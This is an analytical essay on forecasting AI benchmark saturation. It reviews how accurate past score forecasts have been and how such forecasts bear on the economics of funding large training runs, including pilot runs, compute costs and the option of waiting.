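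This work concerns loss, so it can't show how many of the 28 irregular tasks would become regular with better tuning. But it does make it less likely that the tasks alone cause the irregularity.

### Changes that pilot runs miss

A pilot run tests the methods a developer has at the time of the forecast. By the time the large model is ready, the developer may have better methods, and these may affect large models differently from small ones. Wei and colleagues describe an early experiment in which instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and improved scores only at around 100 billion. Asking a model to write out its reasoning also started to help only at about that size. A developer who had tried either method on small models would have dropped it. Such thresholds can change, and other researchers soon got instruction tuning to work on smaller models of a different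 design.

Letting a model compute for longer when it answers can raise its score without any change in training. In the ten-step example, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time scores 35%. If extra computation lets it check its work and fix half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 95% of the time and its score rises to 60%. A forecast based on training compute alone would leave out this 25-point gain. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) cites the effect of this kind of computation on mathematics scores as an example of a break that couldn't be predicted from past trends.

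The test harness can matter just as much, as the 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Developers can limit this problem by fixing the harness, the number of attempts and the computation allowed per answer before forecasting. They can also do pilot reinforcement learning runs, as Khatri and colleagues did, but neither precaution accounts for methods that haven't been invented yet.

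Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, have got into the training text. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's questions have leaked and a large model has memorised all of them. If it can answer 30% of the rest, its score is 37%. A forecast of 30% would be right about the model's ability but seven points too low for its score. The problem may not show up in pilots, even if they use the same training text, because small models can memorise less. If the benchmark was published between the pilots and the large run, its questions may also be in only the large model's training text.

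Contamination is hard to prove from scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues noticed that INCITE, one of their five model families, differed slightly from the other four, and suspected that benchmark questions had leaked into its training text. This was a guess, and a difference in data quality could have the same effect on scores.

Training on a test's format is a milder version of the problem. A developer can add thousands of exam-style questions to the training text without including any from the test. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the small model's scores rose from mostly near zero to consistently around chance or better when the share of MMLU questions in training was raised from 5% to above 20%. Much of that gain came from learning to reply with a valid option. The compute at which MMLU scores start to rise sharply therefore depends partly on how many exam-style questions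 developers include in training. A forecaster who fits a curve to models trained without such questions will predict a later rise than the one that occurs.

### Does compute still predict performance?

Citing changes like these, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues more broadly that training compute predicts performance less well than it once did, because smaller models now often beat much larger ones, and that it is becoming a poor basis for forecasts. Good evidence supports the first claim. Du and colleagues point out that a Llama model with 13 billion parameters outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it was trained on more text that was better filtered. The best mathematics scores at a fixed model size have risen greatly since then.

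The best answer to Hooker is that these comparisons mix the effect of compute with the effect of better methods. Among models trained the same way, compute still predicts scores well. Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, and loss falls predictably with compute. Developers with the largest computers can also use most improvements in method, so a small model that beats last year's large one doesn't show that this year's large one was a waste.

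Each position holds for a different kind of forecast. A developer comparing pilot runs with a large run a few months later can rely on compute if the methods stay the same. Hooker's objection applies to forecasts such as "this benchmark will saturate at 10²⁶ FLOP", which go out of date as methods improve. Measuring effective compute corrects only roughly for those improvements.

### Which benchmarks are predictable?

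Scores are most predictable on large tests where the pilot models already score well above chance but still well below the ceiling. On such tests, when training methods stayed the same, forecasts from pilot runs have missed by about two to four points on average, for models trained with up to about 200 times the pilots' compute.

Prediction errors vary widely even among ordinary tests. Hu and colleagues' network had an average error of 0.5 points on HellaSwag, 2.0 on MMLU and 5.3 on BoolQ. HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a story, was also one of the tasks on which Du and colleagues saw improvement from the start.

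Forecasts are much less reliable for small tests, for tasks that need many correct steps in a row, and for scores close to the ceiling, where faulty questions and small fitting errors dominate. They are least reliable when every existing model scores at chance. Erdil similarly argues that extrapolation works for tasks AI can already do to some extent and fails for the rest. He points to a 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or reading comprehension.

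For tasks beyond current models, Erdil proposes reasoning from the resources the human brain uses. He estimates that a person's "training" takes about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 30. The largest AI training runs have already passed that figure, so on his account the obstacle is the lack of a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. But he thinks finding one could take anywhere from the compute researchers have used so far, which he estimates at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP, up to 10⁴⁵ FLOP. A range of at least 15 orders of magnitude is a reason to take sudden progress seriously, but forecasters can't use it to predict when a particular benchmark will saturate.

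## How accurate have past saturation forecasts been?

To be gradable, a forecast must name a benchmark, a score, and either a date or an amount of compute. Few published forecasts do this, and most of those predict the best score on a given date rather than when a benchmark will saturate. The record therefore consists mainly of score forecasts on about a dozen benchmarks, usually made a year or two ahead.

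### Forecasts from fitted curves

To forecast BIG-Bench scores for Epoch AI in 2023, David Owen estimated each model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. He converted the loss into "scaled compute", the least training compute that could have produced it. This let him compare small models trained on very large amounts of text with larger ones trained at the ideal ratio of text to model size. He then fitted an S-curve relating scaled compute to the benchmark score.

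To back-test the method, Owen hid the scores of the models with the most scaled compute and predicted them from the rest. His predictions of overall benchmark scores missed by 6 points on average when he extrapolated to ten times more compute, and the error grew as he extrapolated further. Training compute currently takes about 17 months to grow tenfold, so an average error of 6 points would be good for a real forecast. Back-tests are easier than real forecasts, though, because the analyst chooses the shape of the curve after seeing how scores developed.

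Owen's BIG-Bench forecast is hard to grade. He gave a 90% chance of an 80% score by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the amount used to train Grok 4. But his figures are in scaled compute, which is lower than actual compute for models trained on extra text. Grading the forecast would also require BIG-Bench scores for those models.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for predicting benchmark scores. Each method starts from either training compute or release date, and predicts the score directly or through one of two measures of general ability. One measure, PC-1, is roughly an average of a model's scores on other benchmarks. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers.

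They sorted 38 models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. They counted errors only for the leading models. The table shows the typical error in percentage points, measured as the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Starting point | Directly to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
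|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date produced smaller forecast errors than compute in both two-step methods, perhaps because it reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. But some of the test periods lasted only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for the following year would be.

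Pimpale and colleagues based their own forecasts on release date and Elo, because almost every leading model has an Elo rating, while its compute is usually secret. They fitted a straight line to the best rating over time and an S-curve relating ratings to benchmark scores. In February 2025, they used these to forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a human expert's result gets 1.

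Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for simple and highly tuned harnesses because the harness made a large difference to scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. For highly tuned harnesses, they predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 as 80.9% and 82%, so the first forecast was 6 points too high and the second 16 points too low.

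They predicted a top score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, and the best score was 1.13. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because they had data only from lightly tuned harnesses and the 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks. They had also warned that their method left out the extra computation that reasoning models use when answering, so its forecasts might be too low.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when models would reach specific scores, which is closer to a saturation forecast. They expected 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score in February 2026 was about 81%. They expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score about a year before the central date. This was within the interval, but the interval spanned nearly eight years, so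 the result is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

The forecasters expected the top Cybench score to be 66% in January 2026, and their central forecast for reaching 90% was December 2026. The actual score in January was 82%. From that starting point, the same curve would reach 90% around June 2026, so a 16-point error in the score moves the saturation date by about half a year.

### Forecasts from people

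In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Steinhardt reported the first year's results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The contestants had predicted that the best score on MATH would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They had predicted 57.1% on MMLU, and the best model scored 68%. Both results were far outside the range they had considered likely. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video recognition test, but slower on a test with images altered to fool the model.

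The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a model trained further on mathematical text, and its developers published the result on the day the forecasts closed. If the forecasts had closed a day earlier, when the best score was still about 7%, the prediction of 12.7% would have been too high. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, to predict the MATH score for 2026. Minerva reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early.

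Forecasts for the following year were generally more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt graded his own forecasts for June 2023. He had slightly overestimated the best MATH score, which was 69.6% and fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly underestimated the best MMLU score, which fell at the 66th. Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, was about as accurate. Hypermind's forecasters again greatly underestimated MMLU. At one point their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

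The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on many kinds of questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four AI results: scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. AI experts had given these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal alone, AI experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

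The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20. Because the best result on any set counts, and there are many models and several sets, one such lucky result is fairly likely. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but this one result doesn't show that AI was four years ahead of them.

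AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, runs a yearly survey whose participants follow AI closely. For the 2025 survey, 421 people made forecasts around the turn of the year, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and the computer-use test OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast missed by about 10 percentage points on average.

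The survey participants could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, so those who gave them judged their own uncertainty fairly well. Participants did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

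*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI development published in April 2025, also contains checkable predictions. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, compared them with actual progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

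The graders got 65% by averaging the predictions by category, so that the seven of 15 about compute would not dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. Another check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, judged the August 2025 predictions to be only weeks late, but it used a successor to the version of OSWorld named in the scenario. Its verdict also can't apply to SWE-bench Verified, where scores were still below 85% in December.

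The table lists the main forecasts with a specific score. One comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and has graded his own predictions.

| Forecaster and date | Method | Benchmark and target date | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | judgement | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
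| Hypermind, 2021 | judgement | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| AI Digest survey, around January 2025 | judgement | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | judgement | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | judgement | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | judgement | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | judgement | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
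| Pimpale and colleagues, February 2025 | fitted curve | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Pimpale and colleagues | fitted curve | Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 82% |
| Pimpale and colleagues | fitted curve | RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | scenario | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Todd, 2025 | judgement | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% (September 2026) |
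| Forecasting Research Institute experts, late 2025 | judgement | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |

### Do forecasters usually underestimate progress?

Todd thinks that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public most of all. He sees AI company leaders as the main exception. The panel's forecasts support his view. Most of its members expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

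The 2025 forecasts of people who follow AI closely fit this claim less well. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast. Staff of the AI Futures Project did well in the survey overall, but their worst results came from predicting scores that were too high on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

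Forecasters then began to underestimate progress. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest task AI could complete half the time would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she already considered her software forecasts much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes progress in AI programming as faster than its staff had expected, and they shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Todd reports that by October events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from 65%.

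Forecasts are therefore often too low, but this depends on who makes them and when. General forecasters have been too low in most recorded cases. Enthusiasts were close to right or somewhat too high in 2025, then too low in early 2026. Three of the overestimates in the table are for SWE-bench Verified, so much of the evidence of overestimation comes from one benchmark.

The cases are also few and related. When one new model raises the scores on several benchmarks, forecasters who didn't expect it are wrong about all of them, so the four surprises in the 2022 tournament are not independent evidence. Early grading also favours short-range questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, could use only 69 of 111 questions because the rest had not yet resolved clearly, and some of the questions ran for more than six years.

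### Errors about compute, methods and benchmarks

Wrong guesses about compute explain few of the misses. The AI Futures Project found that compute grew mostly as *AI 2027* had predicted, even though scores on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than in the scenario. The size of the largest training run may have been an exception. The project thought no leading company had trained a model with much more compute than GPT-4.5, while Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about eight times GPT-4.5's compute. When estimates differ this much even afterwards, outsiders can't always tell whether a forecast missed because of compute or something else.

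The MMLU forecast for 2023 is the clearest example of an error about the effect of scale. Steinhardt attributed the rise in scores mainly to GPT-4 being larger and better trained, and thought he had slightly underestimated how much that would help.

New methods caused the largest errors. Minerva's maths training raised the top MATH score by more than 40 points at once. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 brought a similar jump on FrontierMath while the AI Digest survey was still open, so forecasts made before and after its announcement can be compared. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters read too much into o3 and also started from too high a baseline. That baseline, 24%, was OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI's highest score for the same model was closer to 19%,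 and Epoch AI's measurements decided the final result.

In early 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, although on the lower part of an S-curve it represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

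Many of the remaining forecast errors concern the benchmark itself. The AI Digest forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was above the practical ceiling of roughly 84% implied by OpenAI's later audit. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained why scores fell short of the forecast, because other analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the problems and models had collectively solved 87% at least once. But models may have solved some of that 87% by luck or because the problems had leaked. The ceiling may explain some of the overestimate, but not all of it, since the best score was a few points below the ceiling. The *AI 2027* forecast of 85% was also above the ceiling.

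Epoch AI later corrected or removed 147 of FrontierMath's 350 problems. If a correct solver would have lost the point on each faulty problem, the highest possible score on the original version was about 58%. The Epoch AI review's author had considered 75% a reasonable forecast for the end of 2025, but that score would then have been impossible. He blamed the miss on misjudging the problems' difficulty, at a time when nobody knew how many were faulty.

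Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath was 32%, and models scored 94%. Epoch AI corrected the test between the forecast and that result, which accounts for part of the 62-point gap. A fairer comparison is with the 40% that models had already reached on the original version by the end of 2025. His forecast was still clearly too low, since models passed it a year early.

OSWorld changed during the forecast year. A major update in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and its makers have since revised the instructions for another 10%. About 10% of the tasks also rely on live web pages. After publishing its review, Epoch AI raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6%, which increased the survey's error from 6 points to nearly 13.

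Grading rules can matter as much as the tasks. In 2023, Steinhardt's contest excluded a MATH result that was about 10 points higher because it relied on training data that the rules didn't allow. One of the question writers had also ruled out calculators. Shortly after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH using a program that runs code. Forecasters who correctly expected models to use such tools would still have gotten the question wrong.

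### Fitted curves and human judgement

Only three benchmarks allow a direct comparison between a published curve and a survey from about the same time. On SWE-bench Verified, the curve from Pimpale and colleagues missed by 6 points and the median forecast in the AI Digest survey missed by 7. On Cybench, the curve missed by 16 points and the survey by 20. On RE-Bench, the curve was 0.40 too low and the survey only 0.03 too low. Three results, all from the same generation of models, are too little evidence to rank the methods.

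The Cybench forecasts suggest a way to combine trend extrapolation with forecasters' judgment. Epoch AI read the explanations that some participants gave and found two probable reasons for the low median. Many hadn't extended the existing trend, and many expected companies to keep quiet about high scores that would draw attention to dangerous hacking abilities. Starting from the trend would have corrected the first mistake. The final score was itself imprecise, because the model solved 32 of only 39 tasks and each task was worth more than 2 points.

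In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple extension of the current trend, or even a forecast of no change, across the 38 questions graded so far. These included questions about climate technology and nuclear weapons, and many concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favours simple rules. But on MATH in 2022, a forecast of no change would have been less accurate than Hypermind's forecast of 12.7%, and no trend in the earlier scores would have predicted Minerva's result.

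Across the tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, but the median of their forecasts was much better than a typical individual forecast. The median did about as well as extrapolating the trend. For a benchmark with an established trend, a fitted curve is a sensible starting point, which several independent forecasters can adjust for new methods and faulty tasks. Judging by the 2025 results, their forecasts would still probably miss by about 10 points a year ahead, and occasionally by 20.

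## What should a saturation forecast change in a decision to fund a training run?

A company funds a training run to earn revenue. It expects more compute to raise the benchmark score, a model with a higher score to be more useful, and customers to pay more for a more useful model. A saturation forecast covers only how compute affects the score. The company also needs to know what the run will cost, how scores relate to usefulness, whether the same result will be cheaper later, and how soon rivals will match it.

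### What the compute would cost

In the earlier worked example, a developer needed between 3.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a 95% score. The range is this wide because one pilot score might have been two points too high or too low. To estimate the cost, suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The middle estimate of 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP then takes 58 million chip-hours, or 24 days on 100,000 chips.

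Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies about $2 per chip-hour, but rental prices have risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives $1.70 an hour for one-year contracts on Nvidia's H100 chip in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53.

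| Second pilot's score | Compute for a 95% score | Cost at $2.00 an hour | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $43 million | $59 million |
| 70% | 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $115 million | $158 million |
| 68% | 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $389 million | $533 million |

The higher rent adds 37% to the bill, while the uncertainty in the forecast can change it by a factor of nine. The costs also depend on the assumed chip speed. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but at the bottom of the range that Denain and Wu assume, an H100 would perform only about 1.5 × 10¹⁴, and every cost in the table would be 2.7 times higher.

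In the same example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $2 million at the October rent and was predicted to score 83%, or between 81% and 86% allowing for the pilot's error. Raising the score to 95% would cost another $156 million, so the developer could first use the $2 million run as a third pilot. At a score of 83%, a 500-question test has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The third pilot could therefore rule out the cheapest or the most expensive case, but it probably couldn't distinguish either from the middle case.

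These prices exclude experiments done before the final run. The developer can't recover what it has already spent on those experiments, so that money shouldn't affect the decision to fund the run.

### When the test has run out

If a forecast puts saturation at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, training beyond that point may still improve the model at things customers pay for. The extra compute would be wasted only if the developer were selling the benchmark score itself.

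A flat benchmark score is poor evidence that the market has stopped growing. The best score on SWE-bench Verified hardly moved between the end of 2025 and February 2026, but Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later, according to SemiAnalysis, with demand soaring for its Claude Opus 4.6 model and its programming tool, Claude Code. Some of that growth probably came from customers discovering what earlier models could already do, so it doesn't measure the value of the extra training.

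A small gain near the ceiling can also be worth more than a large gain lower down. In the earlier example of a ten-step job, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 90% looks like slow progress on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the model three times as useful to a customer who wants the whole job done.

A score can also rise without any benefit to customers, either because the developer trained on the test's format or, if the test is small, by chance. A developer who expects a benchmark to saturate before the planned run finishes should therefore drop it from the case for funding and use a test on which models can still improve, preferably one close to the work customers want done. A capability index avoids the ceiling, but nobody has established how much an extra point on one is worth in dollars.

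### Does more training compute save people time?

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) directly tested the link between training compute and usefulness. In the experiment, 300 professional translators completed a total of 1,800 short tasks. Each translator was randomly assigned to work either without AI or with one of 13 language models, and three experienced translators graded the results. Having a model cut the average time per task from ten minutes to just under seven. Among translators with a model, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 12.3% less time per task, a grade 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale, and 16.1% higher earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work. The time saving was 21.1% for slower translators and 4.9% for faster ones.

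In a second *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* paper, Merali (2025) repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took about 26 minutes on average. The effect of compute was weaker. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time per task, but an effect of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.31). The effect of a model's release date was clearer, with each year of progress cutting task time by about 8% (p = 0.04).

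Merali attributes a little over half of that yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms. The split depends on the imprecise compute estimate, and larger models also tend to be newer, so some of the gain he attributes to compute may come from better algorithms. For someone deciding on a run, the 8% deserves more trust than the split, but it describes a year of progress across the industry rather than what a developer gains by paying for a bigger run.

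When the models did the self-contained writing and analysis tasks alone, ten times as much compute raised their quality grade by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged above 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 working alone and about 4.35 working with a model, whichever model they had. They improved weak models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse.

A benchmark that tests models alone would have shown steady improvement here, while the customers' finished work stayed the same. The value of a better model may therefore depend on how much of a job customers hand over to it. I don't expect the gap to be this large in every profession, because translators produced better work with larger models. People in ordinary jobs also know things about their employer and clients that a task description leaves out.

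Merali also found much smaller gains from AI on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. AI raised total earnings by $1.58 a minute on self-contained tasks and by $0.34 on multi-step ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. But participants had only a plain chatbot with little access to tools. Developers now sell agents that can carry out such steps, so this result is probably out of date.

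Even a small time saving can pay for a large run if enough people use the model. At the October rent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $171 million more than one of 10²⁵. If the larger model saves 6% of a 25-minute task and the worker's time is worth $1 a minute, each task saves $1.50, and 114 million tasks cover the difference. If the developer can charge for only a fifth of the saving, it takes 570 million tasks. This estimate omits the higher cost of running a larger model, and the 6% is uncertain, but the number of users matters as much as the size of the improvement.

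Merali estimates that AI progress could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade, which is probably too high. He multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%) by labour's share of costs (57%) and by the average saving per task, but for the saving he uses a productivity gain of 175%. A saving can't exceed 100%, and a worker who becomes 2.75 times as productive saves 64% of the labour cost. Using 64% in the same formula gives about 7%.

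### Diminishing returns

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argued in *Scaling AI* that larger budgets bring diminishing returns. By its estimates, raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%. From $100 million upwards, each tenfold increase in budget removes roughly a fifth of the remaining failures.

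The arithmetic is sound for a fixed method and agrees with the curves that developers fit to their pilot runs, but methods have improved. CSET noted that the record pass rates were already above its projections because people had found better ways to use existing models. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a harder programming test, later more than doubled in a year and a half, without any developer spending close to a trillion dollars on a training run.

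CSET also saw early signs that growth in the largest runs was slowing. But between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute of the largest known run grew nearly fourfold a year. Epoch AI knew of no larger run by September 2026, so either growth has slowed or developers have become more secretive. Chip supply may also become a limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

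A funder can accept CSET's curve and still pay for the larger run. The curve gives the cost of each extra point, and CSET acknowledges that a small improvement may lead to a valuable ability. The ten-step job above is one example.

### When a pilot run is worth its price

A forecast has financial value only if it can change the decision. Suppose a run costs 400 and returns 700 if the model succeeds commercially, but nothing if it fails. The run breaks even at a 57% chance of success. At 50%, it loses 50 on average, so a sensible company doesn't fund it.

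Now suppose a pilot costs 10 and correctly predicts success or failure 80% of the time. Out of 100 such projects, 50 would succeed and 50 would fail. The pilots predict success for 40 of the good projects and 10 of the bad ones. The company funds those 50 runs for 20,000, earns 28,000 from the 40 successes and pays 1,000 for the 100 pilots. It comes out 7,000 ahead, or 70 per project. Without the pilots, it would have funded none of the runs.

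If the company starts out 80% confident, it would fund every run without a pilot, so a pilot can only lead it to cancel some. With a perfect pilot, it cancels one in five. The table shows the average profit per project, with the share of runs that go ahead in brackets.

| Chance of success before the pilot | No pilot | Pilot that is right 80% of the time | Perfect pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 (none) | −10 (none) | 50 (20%) |
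| 50% | 0 (none) | 70 (50%) | 140 (50%) |
| 80% | 160 (all) | 166 (68%) | 230 (80%) |
| 90% | 230 (all) | 220 (all) | 260 (90%) |

The imperfect pilot is worth buying only when the initial chance of success is between about 28% and 82%. At 20% or 90%, the company would make the same choice whatever the result, so the money spent on the pilot is wasted. At 80%, the pilot is barely worth its price, since half of the runs the company cancels after a bad result would have succeeded. Whether better forecasting leads to more or fewer training runs therefore depends on how optimistic companies were to begin with.

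The 80% in this example is the pilot's accuracy about commercial success, but real pilots predict scores. Suppose a pilot correctly predicts whether the model will reach its target score 95% of the time, and reaching the target and succeeding commercially go together 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the pilot is right about commercial success 77% of the time, and at even odds it adds 60 per project. If scores and success go together only 60% of the time, accuracy drops to 59% and the pilot loses about 4 per project. In that case, even a pilot that predicted scores perfectly would only break even, and the company would do better to spend its next dollar learning what customers want than on a more precise scaling law.

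A company can also start the run and decide partway through whether to continue, for example by using the method described earlier to predict final scores from the first 20% of training. This check costs 80, compared with 10 for the cheap pilot, though the 80 counts towards the run if the company continues. With even odds and 80% accuracy, the check adds 40 per project, while the pilot adds 70. The check would have to be right about 89% of the time to do better than the pilot.

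### Is it better to wait?

A company can also postpone a run rather than fund it now or abandon it. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, with a range of two to six, and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 each year. Together, these cut the cost of training to the same result by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a run that costs 400 now would cost 200 in six months and 100 in a year.

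Customers are also paying less for the same performance. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined benchmark results with the prices of running models between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, because newer models often charge less per token but use many more tokens. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The estimate is fairly solid for GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, where it rests on 138 prices for 93 models. It is much less solid for SWE-bench Verified, where it rests on 21 prices for 19 models.

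These are prices for running finished models, so they can't be used to estimate how fast training gets cheaper. They matter to a funder because a company that waits a year will sell the same ability at a much lower price. The table shows both effects for a run that is certain to succeed and, if done today, would cost 400 and return 700.

| Delay | Cost of the run | Profit if the return stays at 700 | Profit if the return falls fivefold a year |
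|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Six months | 200 | 500 | 113 |
| One year | 100 | 600 | 40 |

The right-hand column is pessimistic, because lower prices partly reflect lower running costs and usually attract more customers. Still, a six-month delay is worthwhile only if the return stays above 500.

Rising rents further weaken the case for waiting. Over the first part of 2026, rents rose 35% for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If rents rise 60% a year while algorithms improve threefold, the run in the table costs 213 after a year instead of 100. Rents may now be falling for some buyers. Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* relays a report that contract rents for newer Nvidia chips fell 10% in November 2026. But it also relays Elon Musk's remark that large, well-connected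 clusters, which large training runs need, were getting more expensive.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the leading models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because the models got larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending per run of the test. A forecast that a new model will score ten points higher is therefore incomplete without an estimate of the cost per answer, since a customer may prefer the cheaper model.

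### How long should a run last?

The same reasoning limits the length of a training run. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, considered a developer who must finish by a fixed date and wants as much effective compute per dollar as possible. Starting early gives more time to train, but with older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of L years yields effective compute in proportion to

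L × e^(−gL)

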